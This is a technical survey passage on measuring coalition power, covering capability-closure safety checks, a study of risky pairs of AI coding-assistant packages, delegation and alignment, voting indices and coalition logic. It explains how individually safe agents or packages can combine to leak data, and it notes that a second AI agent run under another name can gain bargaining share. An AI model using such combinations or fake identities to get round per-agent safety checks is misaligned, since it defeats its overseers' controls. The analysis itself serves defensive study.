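The safety criterion is itself a skill game in which each minimal unsafe set is a task, and a coalition has value 1 if it can do at least one of these tasks and 0 otherwise. This power function is monotone, so adding an agent can never make an unsafe coalition safe. Monotonicity is a sensible default for modeling attackers but describes a guard poorly. Agents in Spera's model never lose a capability, so the model cannot represent a new member that monitors the others or revokes their permissions.

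### Computing the closure

Spera suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets once and then comparing each new coalition with the list, but the list can be very long. If a forbidden result takes twenty steps and each step can be done in two ways, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets. For a single coalition, it is easier to compute the closure of its pool directly, which takes time roughly proportional to the total length of the rules. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), proves that this calculation is equivalent to evaluating if-then rules in a simple database language, so existing database methods can update the answer when a rule changes.

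Two of Spera's theoretical claims do not hold up. One is that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, and so presumably intractable for large sets. This can be decided by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure after removing each member in turn, which takes eleven quick calculations for a set of ten capabilities. The difficulty is in the length of the list of minimally unsafe sets, which is a separate problem.

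The other claim is that acquiring capabilities has diminishing returns, measured by how much the closure grows. Spera's own smallest example, in which two capabilities jointly produce a third, contradicts this. Starting from nothing, acquiring either of the two adds 1 to the closure, and then acquiring the other adds 2. Spera uses diminishing returns to argue that always picking the capability with the largest immediate gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. That argument fails when skills are complementary. The proof that two safe agents can be unsafe together uses neither claim.

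### How often combinations occur

Spera also measured how often real tool use involves capabilities that depend on several others at once, using 900 multi-tool records from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two annotators who checked a tenth of the sample agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). TaskBench already came with labelled dependencies.

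| Benchmark | Share with a joint dependency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 47.4% | 43.1–51.8% |
| TaskBench | 36.5% | 31.9–41.3% |
| Both | 42.6% | 39.4–45.8% |

Spera then compared three planners on the records with joint dependencies and counted how often each started a step before all the step's conditions were met. On real runs in which some tools returned results later than others, a fixed workflow started steps too early in 38.2% of cases and a planner based on pairwise links in 21.4%. The planner that used the full rules never did, but this follows from its design and is not an experimental finding.

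These figures suggest that rules with several conditions are common, though results from two other benchmarks were still pending. They do not show how often such rules lead to harm, because Spera did not test any pair of agents for safety.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, came closer to measuring that. They studied add-on packages that users install in AI coding assistants, so the coalition consists of packages inside one agent. They collected 1,520 packages from ClawHub, a public registry, and scanned each for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They also drew up ten forbidden combinations. For example, a package that reads files and another that sends data could together leak private documents.

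Of the 1,520 packages, 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves. These form 211,575 pairs, of which the scanner flagged 47,075, or 22.25%. But the scanner matched text patterns and often misread the text. For example, it could count "no API keys needed" as evidence that a package handles credentials. A language model's labels for 50 packages agreed with the scanner's only slightly better than chance.

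Wang and colleagues therefore audited 200 matches between a flagged pair and a forbidden combination. Two language models assessed the matches first, and a human made the final decision. Weighted by how common each combination was, 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. By that estimate, at most about 7% of all the pairs are risky, which is far below 22% but still thousands of pairs that a check of single packages would miss. A second, independent reviewer could change the estimate, because the audit relied on one person who saw the models' assessments first.

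The study covers only pairs of packages, but any larger set of individually safe packages that breaks its policy must contain a pair that already breaks it. This is because each of the three forbidden combinations with three capabilities contains a shorter forbidden combination. The same would not be true of a policy that forbade three capabilities together without forbidding any smaller combination of them.

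### Sharing, missing rules and degrees of skill

Pooling assumes that every member can use every other member's skills without loss. This is realistic for packages that run inside one agent with shared memory and permissions. But if one agent can read a secret file and a separate agent has a network connection, they can leak the file only if the first can pass its contents to the second. If a developer blocks that channel, the union of their skills overstates what they can do. Even when the channel is open, the agents have to use it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests depended on the model and the request, and was no higher with a matching pair of packages than with an unrelated pair.

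The closure also depends on someone having written down the rules. Adding a rule can only enlarge the closure, so a missing rule can make an unsafe coalition look safe but never the reverse, while a false rule can make a safe coalition look unsafe. An "unsafe" verdict therefore holds if the few rules behind it are correct, but a "safe" verdict requires the whole list to be complete. Spera hopes to learn rules from records of past tool use but leaves open how much data this would take. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict for every agent with a general-purpose computer whether it will run a given dangerous program. A complete list is therefore unlikely for agents that write their own code.

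Finally, a skill in these models is either present or absent. Tran-Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *An efficient vector-based representation for coalitional games*, give each agent a level in every skill and each goal a minimum level. This is more realistic, but it again raises the question of how levels combine. Two agents with coding level 2 can meet a goal that requires level 4 if their levels add, but not if only the highest level in the coalition counts.

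Agents are also not perfectly reliable, which gives duplicated skills a value that the basic model leaves out. Suppose a task needs three skills, each supplied by a different agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The coalition then succeeds about 73% of the time. Adding an equally reliable backup for one of the skills, which steps in when the first agent fails, raises this to about 80%. The gain depends on the two agents failing on different occasions. Copies of the same model may well fail on the same inputs, and then the second copy adds little.

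## Acting through a representative

Pooling skills assumes that every member of a coalition works, but many groups send one member to act for the rest, as when a company sends a lawyer to court or a software service passes each request to one of several models. The group's strength then depends on who acts and whether that agent wants what the others want. If the representative votes or negotiates, the merging of several parties into one also matters.

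### The strongest member acts

The simplest rule is the champion function. In a pillage game, Rowat and Kerber define it as the largest holding in the coalition:

π(C, x) = max xᵢ over the members i of C

For contests of ability, where xᵢ becomes the member's ability, this gives the earlier rule that the stronger member acts for both. That rule is monotone in membership and resources but not responsive. Resource monotonicity holds in its strict form, because if every member gets richer, so does the richest.

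Under the champion function, a coalition in a pillage game is only as powerful as its richest member, so partners don't help with attack or defence. Suppose A, B and C hold 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If a coalition's power is the sum of its members' holdings, B and C can rob A, because their combined 0.6 exceeds A's 0.4. Under the champion function, their power is only 0.3, so A can take everything.

An equal split among any number of agents is stable because no group of robbers is stronger than a single victim. Every other division is unstable because the richest agents can rob everyone else and share the proceeds equally. The core, or set of stable divisions, therefore consists of exactly the equal splits among any group of agents, which makes 7 divisions for three agents and 1,023 for ten. Rowat and Kerber show that no power function that treats all agents alike has a larger core. The equal split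 among three agents is in the core here only because two agents can't combine their power against the third.

### A random member, or the weakest

A group that can't choose its representative may get a random member, in which case its expected strength is the average of its members' abilities. Other groups are only as strong as their weakest member. A convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship, and a thief who wants a shared password needs to fool only the most gullible person who knows it.

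Take a group with abilities 8 and 4, and add one newcomer.

| Function | Before | Newcomer of 2 | Newcomer of 6 | Newcomer of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 4.67 | 6 | 7.33 |
| Minimum | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If k members have average ability a, a newcomer of ability s changes the average by (s − a)/(k + 1), so the average falls whenever s is less than a. The minimum is worse, because no newcomer can raise it. Both functions violate coalition monotonicity and responsiveness, so a group valued this way can lose from recruiting. They are monotone in resources, however, so the group gains from training its members.

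The champion function assumes that the group knows which agent is best, and among specialists the best agent changes from task to task. Suppose half of all requests are legal and half are medical. Agent A scores 9 on legal requests and 6 on medical ones, and agent B scores 3 and 9. A alone averages 7.5, and perfect routing would raise the average to 9. A router that picks the better agent with probability p averages 4.5 + 4.5p, so it must be right more than two thirds of the time to beat A alone. If the router is right only 60% of the time, adding B makes the service worse.

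### Adding capacity but not skill

Even a perfect champion can only do so much work. Wolansky (2015), in *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games*, deals with this by combining two rules. Each agent i has a capacity Mᵢ, the number of customers it can serve, and a skill ψᵢ(x), the profit it can make with customer x. A cartel J then has:

- Capacity: the sum of Mᵢ over its members
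- Skill with customer x: the largest ψᵢ(x) among its members

Ten copies of one program therefore have ten times its capacity and exactly its skill.

To value a cartel, Wolansky divides the customers between it and a rival cartel of all the other agents. The division maximises the two cartels' total profit, and market prices would produce the same division. The cartel's value is the profit from the customers it gets, counting both what the customers gain and what the agents earn.

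This value can fall when the cartel recruits a more skilled member. Suppose there are two equally large groups of customers, X and Y. Agents 1 and 3 can each serve one group, and agent 2 has almost no capacity.

| Agent | Profit with X | Profit with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

When agent 1 competes alone, its rivals have a combined skill of 11 for X and 8 for Y. Total profit is 10 + 8 = 18 if agent 1 serves X and 2 + 11 = 13 if it serves Y, so agent 1 gets X and is worth 10. If agents 1 and 2 form a cartel against agent 3, the cartel has a skill of 11 for X and 8 for Y. Total profit is then 11 + 1 = 12 if the cartel serves X and 8 + 5 = 13 if it serves Y, so the cartel gets Y and is worth only 8.

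The recruit improved the cartel most where profits were lower, so the best overall division moved the cartel there. Wolansky proves that an agent's value can fall in this way when its skill with every customer rises, but not if that skill at least doubles with every customer. The game is superadditive when all agents' skills are multiples of one function and total capacity equals the number of customers. The same customers are then worth most to every agent, though some agents make more profit than others.

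The example also shows a weakness of the rule, which credits the cartel with agent 2's skill for every customer even though agent 2 can serve hardly any. That is reasonable if agent 2 can teach agent 1 or give it a copy of its software. Otherwise, the cartel can deliver far less than the rule predicts.

### A representative with other aims

So far the representative has used all its ability for the group. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates, and an agent is the one who acts for them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies several principals who each delegate to one machine, and measures capability and alignment separately.

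Capability is how well an agent pursues its own aims, given what the others do. If its worst possible result is worth 20 to it, its best is worth 100, and it achieves 80, its capability is (80 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.75.

Alignment compares the agent's preferences with the principal's. Multiplying someone's payoffs by ten doesn't change what they prefer, so both lists of payoffs first have to go onto a common scale. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the mean from each list and divide by its length as a vector. Alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the two lists, which works out as

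alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the payoffs. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0. Unrelated preferences score 0.29 rather than 0.5, so a score of 0.3 is less reassuring than it looks.

The model has one agent for each principal, so applying it to a coalition means treating the members as a single principal, for example by averaging their payoffs. Here is a representative with three options:

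| Option | Members' average payoff | Representative's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 |
| Q | 8 | 9 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.87 and the alignment is 0.74. A fully capable representative picks Q, and the members lose 2 on average. A representative that picks P has a capability of 6/9, or 0.67, but gives the members their best result. A more capable representative can therefore produce a worse outcome for the group when their aims differ.

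This can also break the monotonicity of the champion function. Suppose a faithful member would produce 6 for the group, while a newcomer could produce 10 but would keep half for itself. If the members choose who acts, they stay with the faithful member and still get 6, but if the strongest member automatically takes over, they get 5. The champion function remains monotone only if the group can refuse its most capable member.

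When each group has its own representative, the representatives also interact with one another. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway serves each car's objective better whatever the other car does, so both take it and cause congestion. Their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3, but would have got 4 and 6 if the first car had taken the beach road, which its passenger prefers.

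Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper bound on what the principals lose compared with their best possible average payoff. It is a sum of four parts:

- Misalignment between each agent and its principal
- Agents' mistakes in pursuing their own aims
- Agents' failure to cooperate with one another
- Differences in how much weight each principal's wishes get

In some games, perfectly aligned and individually perfect agents still lose almost everything the principals could have gained, because each does best by acting against the common interest. Adding perfect cooperation guarantees only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. The agents may still favour one principal's wishes over another's, just as a coalition's single representative may favour some members' wishes over others'.

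Sourbut and colleagues tested how much each measure matters by varying one at a time in small random games while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. This ranking may not hold for harder tasks, because the games had only about ten outcomes, which makes coordination easy. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data than capability, but the data listed everyone's payoffs, whereas a group that hires a representative usually has to guess the representative's aims from the results.

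### A person and an AI system who take turns

The representative may also change from one decision to the next. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, model a coalition of a person and an AI system. Each proposes an action at every step, but only one of the two actions takes effect.

Whether the person or the AI system prevails depends on how differently they have behaved so far. The model measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a number from 0 to 1 based on how often each has chosen every action. Two thresholds divide this scale into agreement, disagreement and a middle zone with its own rule. In the long run, the AI system dominates if the two always agree, and the person dominates if they never agree.

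Taking turns can make the coalition's choices inconsistent even if each member is consistent. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó give this example:

| Outcome | Value to the person | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the person decides between A and B, and between B and C, the coalition chooses A over B and B over C. If the AI system decides between A and C, the coalition chooses C over A, which completes a cycle. A trader could exploit this cycle. If the coalition starts with C, the person would pay a little to swap C for B, then pay again to swap B for A. The AI system would then pay to swap A for C, so the coalition would have C again but less money.

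Calling these choices the coalition's preferences is a stretch, since two members who disagree are making them. The cycle would disappear if the same member made all three comparisons. But an outsider can still profit from the cycle if control passes between them predictably.

The model also defines the coalition's reward as the payoff of only the member whose action took effect. If the person and the AI system take turns, with the person choosing A and the AI system choosing C, the coalition's reward is 0.9 every time, but the person averages only 0.75 and the AI system 0.55. A power function based on this reward would leave out what each member loses when the other chooses.

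### The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index

In bargaining and voting, even a perfectly able and loyal representative may get less than the members would have got separately, because it counts as one participant instead of several.

To measure this, we need to know what an agent adds to each possible coalition. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, write the contribution of agent i to a coalition S without it as

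Δᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

The two standard measures are weighted averages of these contributions over all coalitions S that do not include i. With n agents in total and |S| members in S, the weights are:

- Shapley value: |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!
- Banzhaf value: 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Shapley weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the agents arrive in random order. The Banzhaf value treats all coalitions of the other agents as equally likely. In a vote, the Banzhaf value is the chance that i's vote decides the outcome, which is how Penrose measured influence.

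Shapley values always add up to the worth of the grand coalition, so they can serve as shares of it. Banzhaf values need not, but dividing each by their total gives the Banzhaf index, whose values add up to one.

Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and A and B merge into a bloc that votes or bargains as a single player.

| Rule | Measure | A and B apart, added up | A and B as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
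| Any two can decide | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1 |
| Any two can decide | Banzhaf index | 2/3 | 1 |
| Any two can decide | Banzhaf value | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 |
| All three must agree | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| All three must agree | Banzhaf index | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| All three must agree | Banzhaf value | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 |

If any two can decide, the bloc no longer needs C and takes everything. If all three must agree, the bloc and C can each prevent a deal, so each gets half. When all must agree and only one agent stays outside the bloc, the loss from merging grows with the size of the bloc. If nine of ten agents merge, their combined share falls from 9/10 to 1/2, and the remaining agent's share rises from 1/10 to 1/2.

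The Banzhaf value doesn't change under either rule, because the Banzhaf value of a merged bloc always equals the sum of the two agents' separate values. A merger can therefore lower the agents' share without lowering their influence as measured by the Banzhaf value. Let S be any coalition of the other agents. A can join S before or after B, and B can join before or after A. These four contributions add up to 2[v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S)], which is twice what the bloc adds to S. The factor of two cancels because the merged game has one player fewer, which doubles the weight on each coalition.

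### Complements lose by merging and substitutes gain

Whether merging two agents raises or lowers their Shapley value depends on what they do for outsiders. We can break a coalition's worth into dividends. A group's dividend is what it produces beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it, and the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members.

A merger affects a dividend only if its group T contains both A and B. If T has t members, A and B together get 2/t of the dividend before the merger and 1/(t − 1) after it. When t = 2, they get all of it either way. When t = 3, their share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and it also falls in larger groups. A smaller share is worse for them if the dividend is positive and better if it is negative.

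When all three must agree, the only dividend is 1 for the whole group, and A and B lose a sixth of it by merging. When any two can decide, each pair has a dividend of 1. The pair dividends add up to 3, but the whole group is worth only 1, so its dividend is −2. By merging, A and B bear half of this deduction instead of two thirds, which raises their total by 1/3.

The same arithmetic applies to skills. Suppose a task is worth 1 and needs three skills, one from each agent. If two agents merge, their combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because each could block the task separately before the merger. Now suppose A and B have the same skill, and C needs only one of them. C gets 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each, because C can replace either with the other. If A and B merge, C can no longer do this, and their combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A sellers' cartel gains in the same way, even though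 the merger makes nobody more productive.

### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

The economist John Harsanyi noticed the same loss in bargaining theory, where it is called the joint-bargaining paradox. In John Nash's standard model, each party can veto a deal, and the agreement maximises the product of the parties' gains. Suppose three equal parties divide a total of 1 and value each unit the same. The product is largest when each gets 1/3. If A and B bargain as one party, the product has only two factors and is largest when each side gets 1/2. A and B then get 1/4 each, less than the 1/3 each would get by bargaining separately.

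This seems to contradict the common belief that people bargain better together. Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues attribute the loss to the number of parties with a right to speak. Treating a group as a single bargainer replaces its members' separate rights to speak with one, which benefits the outsiders.

The paradox disappears if C still treats the bloc as two parties, so that the bloc's gain counts twice in the product. The agreement then maximises x²(1 − x), where x is the bloc's share. The maximum is at x = 2/3, which is what A and B had together before. We can't tell from the mathematics which version is right for a real negotiation, because that depends on whether both members still have to sign and whether C could make a deal with one of them without the other.

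The common belief that unions help workers also comes largely from cases where an employer can replace one worker with another. Those workers are substitutes, and they gain by bargaining together. In Harsanyi's case, nobody is replaceable and everyone already has a veto.

The paradox also gives people a reason to split up. Someone who faces one other party with a veto gets 1/2, but would get 2/3 by posing as two independent parties. A company would have to found a convincing subsidiary to do this, which is expensive. Running a second AI agent under another name is much cheaper. The defence is to count owners instead of agents.

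### When annexing a vote lowers the index

In voting, one agent may also take over another's vote outright. Felsenthal and Machover pointed out that this can lower the Banzhaf index of the voter who takes over. Suppose seven voters have weights of 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the quota is 11. The largest voter annexes one of the smallest and now has a weight of 7.

| Voter | Banzhaf value before | Value after | Index before | Index after |
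|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest voter | 0.516 | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.472 |
| Voter with weight 5 | 0.484 | 0.469 | 0.449 | 0.417 |
| Each remaining small voter | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

The annexation makes the largest voter more influential because the bloc's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two voters' values. But it also doubles the influence of each of the four remaining small voters. Total influence rises proportionally more than the largest voter's, so that voter's share of the total, its Banzhaf index, falls. A voter who wants to decide outcomes should still accept the extra vote. The lower index matters only if the voters are dividing a fixed prize in proportion to it.

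Haris Aziz and co-authors found that annexing a heavier voter can even give a voter a lower index than annexing a lighter one. With a quota of 9 and weights of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a voter with weight 3 reaches an index of 0.412 by annexing the voter with weight 2, but only 0.400 by annexing the other voter with weight 3. Its influence is again higher in the case where its index is lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.44. They also studied the reverse, where a voter splits its weight among several identities, and proved that determining whether any such split benefits the voter is NP-hard. A voter with many possible splits may therefore have no quick way to tell which ones help.

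### Parties in the Bundestag

Pitz and Ferraz calculate power in the German parliament elected in February 2025, whose parties are themselves blocs of members. Without the one independent seat for a minority party, 315 of the remaining 629 seats make a majority.

| Party | Seats | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats) | 208 | 0.400 |
| AfD (far right) | 152 | 0.233 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 120 | 0.233 |
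| Greens | 85 | 0.067 |
| The Left | 64 | 0.067 |

The SPD and the Greens have a combined Shapley value of 0.300. If they merged, they would have 205 seats, and any two of the three largest blocs would have a majority. Each of those blocs would then have a Shapley value of 0.333, and the Left would have zero, because adding it would never turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

If the Left joined the merger too, the bloc's power would still be 0.333, which is less than the 0.367 the three parties have in total when they are separate. Much of the benefit goes to the AfD, whose power rises from 0.233 to 0.333. But once the SPD and the Greens have merged, the Left has no power, so it loses none by joining them.

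This calculation assumes that every coalition is possible, although the other parties refuse to govern with the AfD. Pitz and Ferraz allow for such refusals by giving every coalition a cohesion score, which measures how likely its members are to work together. When they rule out all coalitions with the AfD and treat the others as equally cohesive, the CDU/CSU has 0.522, the AfD has 0, and the three parties on the left have 0.478 between them.

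Under this assumption, merging all three would raise their total to 0.5, since neither the merged party nor the CDU/CSU could form a majority without the other. Whether the merger helps or harms them therefore depends on the cohesion scores, which are the modeller's judgement of who is willing to work with whom.

### What the members of a bloc gain

A powerful bloc isn't necessarily good for its members. If nine voters decide by simple majority, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.273. Suppose three of them form a bloc that votes internally first and then casts all three votes for whatever its majority prefers.

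The bloc has a Banzhaf value of 0.781. A member decides the bloc's position when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so its own influence is 0.5 × 0.781 = 0.391. This is up from the original 0.273, while each outsider's influence falls to 0.156. If everyone's opinion is random, a member gets the outcome it wants in 70% of votes, up from 64%, although it sometimes has to vote against its own opinion.

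Adding up the three original values would have been misleading, because their sum of 0.820 is more than the bloc's 0.781, yet every member gains. A bloc's value equals the sum of its members' original values when two voters merge, but not when three do.

If one representative casts all three votes as it likes, the bloc is just as strong, but the representative has all 0.781 of its influence and the other two members have none. They benefit only if the representative wants what they want. Two equal voters who merge and take turns at random neither gain nor lose influence, because each controls the sum of their votes half the time.

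### When a single representative pays

For work that one agent can do, a group acting through a representative is at least as strong as any single member, provided that it can recognise its best member for the task and refuse one whose aims differ too much from its own. A group that fails at either may do better with fewer members. For large amounts of work, the group also needs enough capacity behind the representative.

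In a majority vote, a minority can come close to control by voting as a bloc, as the bloc of three out of nine shows. In a negotiation where everyone has a veto, parties that merge into one representative lose a seat, and the representative has to make up for that loss. With three parties, A and B's combined share of the gains falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when they merge, so merging benefits them only if it increases the total gains by more than a third.

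Acting through one representative may benefit A and B by making agreement more likely. Suppose each party independently accepts a proposed deal with probability p. If A and B negotiate separately, together they expect 2/3 × p³ of the gains. If one representative can accept for both, they expect 1/2 × p², which is more whenever p is below 3/4. For example, with p = 0.6, merging raises their expected share from 0.144 to 0.18.

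This works only if the representative can accept a deal without asking A and B. If both must still approve it, the chance of agreement goes back to p³ while their share stays at 1/2, so they would have given up a seat without making agreement more likely. But if the representative needs no approval, A and B can't stop it if its aims differ from theirs.

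## What a coalition can guarantee against everyone else

A representative who needs no approval can settle a matter whatever the other members do. Similarly, under Pauly's definition of effectivity, a coalition has the power to bring about a result if it can guarantee that result whatever the other agents do. Measuring power this way takes more information than adding up resources or pooling skills, because you need to know every agent's possible actions and the outcome of each combination.

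### Max-min values and alpha powers

The numerical version is the max-min value of a coalition C:

v(C) = max over σ_C of [ min over σ₋C of u(σ_C, σ₋C) ]

Here σ_C is a joint action of the members, σ₋C is a joint action of everyone else, and u is what the coalition gets. For each joint action of the members, the worst case is the lowest u that the outsiders' actions could produce. The max-min value is the highest of these worst cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used it as a coalition's worth when they introduced characteristic functions.

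Pauly's coalition logic lists the sets of outcomes each coalition can force, without assigning them numerical values. A set of outcomes X is an alpha power of C if some joint action of C keeps the result in X whatever the outsiders do. Equivalently, C has a max-min value of 1 when u is 1 for outcomes in X and 0 for all others. Small sets are more valuable because a coalition that can guarantee X can also guarantee any larger set containing X.

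*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) uses a game that works like a safe with two keys. Each agent plays a (turn the key) or b (leave it), and the safe opens only if both play a.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | Open | Shut |
| Agent 1 plays b | Shut | Shut |

Neither agent alone can guarantee that the safe opens, because the other may play b, but together they can. The max-min values for opening the safe are therefore 0 for each agent alone and 1 for the pair. These values don't measure each agent's veto, which is its ability to guarantee that the safe stays shut.

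To capture such cases, Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, checks whether a coalition can force a result and whether it can force the opposite. There are four possible answers:

- Full control: it can force either.
- Positive determination: it can force only the result.
- Adverse determination: it can force only the opposite.
- Full inability: it can force neither.

Each keyholder alone has adverse determination over opening the safe, and the pair has full control. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the question is whether the coins match. Each player alone has full inability, since the other can prevent either outcome, and the pair again has full control.

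Matching pennies also shows that when a coalition cannot guarantee an outcome, its opponents may still be unable to guarantee preventing it. Player 1 cannot guarantee a match, and player 2 cannot guarantee a mismatch either. To prevent a match, player 2 must show the opposite side of the coin from player 1, but has to choose without seeing player 1's coin.

Randomising helps for the same reason. If player 1 tosses the coin in secret, it matches with probability 1/2 whatever player 2 does, so its max-min value for a match is 1/2. If player 2 learns player 1's choice in advance, that value is 0. Alpha powers are the same in both cases, because they include only what a coalition can make certain.

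### Why a guarantee survives when outsiders join

Suppose coalition C can guarantee X by playing σ_C, and let D be a larger coalition that contains C. Then D can guarantee X too:

1. The members of C play σ_C as before, and the newcomers play anything.
2. Whatever the remaining outsiders do, their actions and the newcomers' actions together are a combination that C already faced.
3. The guarantee covered every such combination, so the result stays in X.

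This is coalition monotonicity. Newcomers cannot hurt, because C's guarantee already allowed for the worst they could do from outside.

The same proof gives v(C) ≤ v(D) if u measures one fixed goal, such as the chance of opening the safe, but not if u is the total of the members' payoffs, because u then changes with the membership. For example, a newcomer who loses 3 in every outcome lowers the total by 3. Superadditivity still holds for such totals, because two coalitions C and D with no common member can each play the action that guarantees its own value and together get at least v(C) + v(D). By Caulier's argument, v is then monotone as long as no coalition has a negative value.

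Alpha powers have their own form of superadditivity. If a coalition C can guarantee X and a separate coalition D can guarantee Y, then C and D together can guarantee both X and Y.

Monotonicity also implies that if a coalition cannot guarantee something, no part of it can. A developer who has shown that ten agents acting together cannot force a gate open does not need to check the 1,022 smaller groups. But showing that no single agent can force it open does not prove that the group can't, as the safe example shows.

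### When one agent's choice removes another's

The proof assumes that the old members can keep playing σ_C after the newcomers arrive. They may not be able to if the newcomers slow them down or outvote them. The members also have to agree on a joint action. Two players who want their coins to match can always make them match if they can talk beforehand, but if each picks a side at random, the coins match only half the time.

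Standard coalition logic makes further assumptions about the game itself. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025) lists three:

- Seriality: every coalition always has some joint action available.
- Independence: if two separate coalitions can each take some action, they can take both at once.
- Determinism: once every agent has acted, only one outcome is possible.

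All three can fail. Independence, for example, fails when two agents are in a room with one chair, because either can sit but they cannot both sit (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026, *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*).

The proof of monotonicity needs a small repair here, because the newcomer cannot play just any action while the first agent sits. In these models, an action counts as available only if everyone else can do something alongside it. The newcomer can therefore choose a compatible action, such as standing, and the pair can guarantee that the first agent sits. Chen and colleagues confirm that coalition monotonicity holds with or without independence.

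Superadditivity does not survive. Each agent can guarantee its own seat, but the pair cannot guarantee two.

The guarantee also becomes weaker than it sounds. Each agent can force the result that it sits and the other does not, so the two hold contradictory guarantees, which Wang proves cannot happen under the standard assumptions. When agents compete for the last chair, or for a file that only one program can lock, alpha powers describe what an agent can do once it has the item, but do not determine who gets it.

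With determinism, all the agents together can bring about any possible outcome, but if determinism fails, even they may lack control. In an example from the logician Marek Sergot, an agent can tilt a table with a vase on it, and the vase may or may not fall and break, so nobody can guarantee that it breaks.

### What an action leaves open

If a set X is an alpha power of a coalition C, then C can guarantee that the result lies in X, but some outcomes in X may be impossible. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) therefore define a stricter notion in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*. X is an actual power of C if C has a joint action that guarantees a result in X and leaves every outcome in X possible.

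Their example is a warehouse gate that two robots control. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot b. Robot b can choose "open" or "close", but its choice matters only if robot a delegates. Delegation works in one version of the system, but in another it is broken, and the gate closes whenever robot a delegates.

| Coalition | Alpha powers, both versions | Actual powers, delegation works | Actual powers, delegation broken |
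|---|---|---|---|
| a | Open; closed; either | Open; closed; either | Open; closed |
| b | Either | Either | Either |
| a and b | Open; closed; either | Open; closed | Open; closed |

The alpha powers are the same in both versions, although b never has a say in the broken one. Every coalition trivially has "either" as an alpha power, since it can guarantee that the gate will be open or closed, but a has "either" as an actual power only if a can leave the choice to b. One can work out the alpha powers from the actual powers, but not the reverse.

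With working delegation, a alone has the actual power "either", but a and b together do not, because nobody remains to whom they could leave the choice. Adding a member has removed an actual power, so actual powers violate coalition monotonicity. Two weaker rules, which Chen and colleagues prove, replace it:

- Each actual power of a larger coalition lies inside some actual power of the smaller one.
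- Each actual power of the smaller coalition is a union of actual powers of the larger one.

Here "either" is the union of "open" and "closed". The larger coalition controls the outcome more precisely, but it can no longer leave the outcome to b.

A coalition's guarantees don't show how much choice it leaves to outsiders. This omission is irrelevant if power means getting one's way, but it matters if outsiders should keep some choice. Suppose one assistant books a trip within budget and leaves the dates to the traveller, while another also fixes the dates. The two rate equally if we check only whether each can guarantee the budget. Socially Friendly Coalition Logic, which builds on actual powers, can distinguish them because it can express that a coalition guarantees one thing while outsiders can still choose among several others.

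With three or more agents, the rules that are sufficient for two no longer ensure that a list of actual powers comes from a possible game, because the powers of overlapping coalitions must also be compatible. Chen and colleagues supply the missing conditions for games in which independence is not assumed. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) reports that later work found a gap in Pauly's original description of alpha powers, but the proof of monotonicity does not rely on that description.

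### Power over many possible goals

Being able to force one particular outcome is not worth much to someone who wants a different one. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, therefore measures an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, which he calls POWER. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner mentored, uses a simplified version:

POWER = average over goals R of [ max over actions a of R(a) ]

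POWER is the agent's average result across goals when it takes the best action for each one. Suppose there are four rooms, and the agent is equally likely to want to be in any one of them. Its POWER is 1 if it can enter all four and 1/2 if it can enter only two.

When other agents are present, an action's result also depends on what they do. Turner first considered assuming that everyone else works against the agent whatever its goal, as the max-min value does, but decided this was not quite right. Stavrianos instead takes the other players' strategies as given and averages the best reward the agent could get against them.

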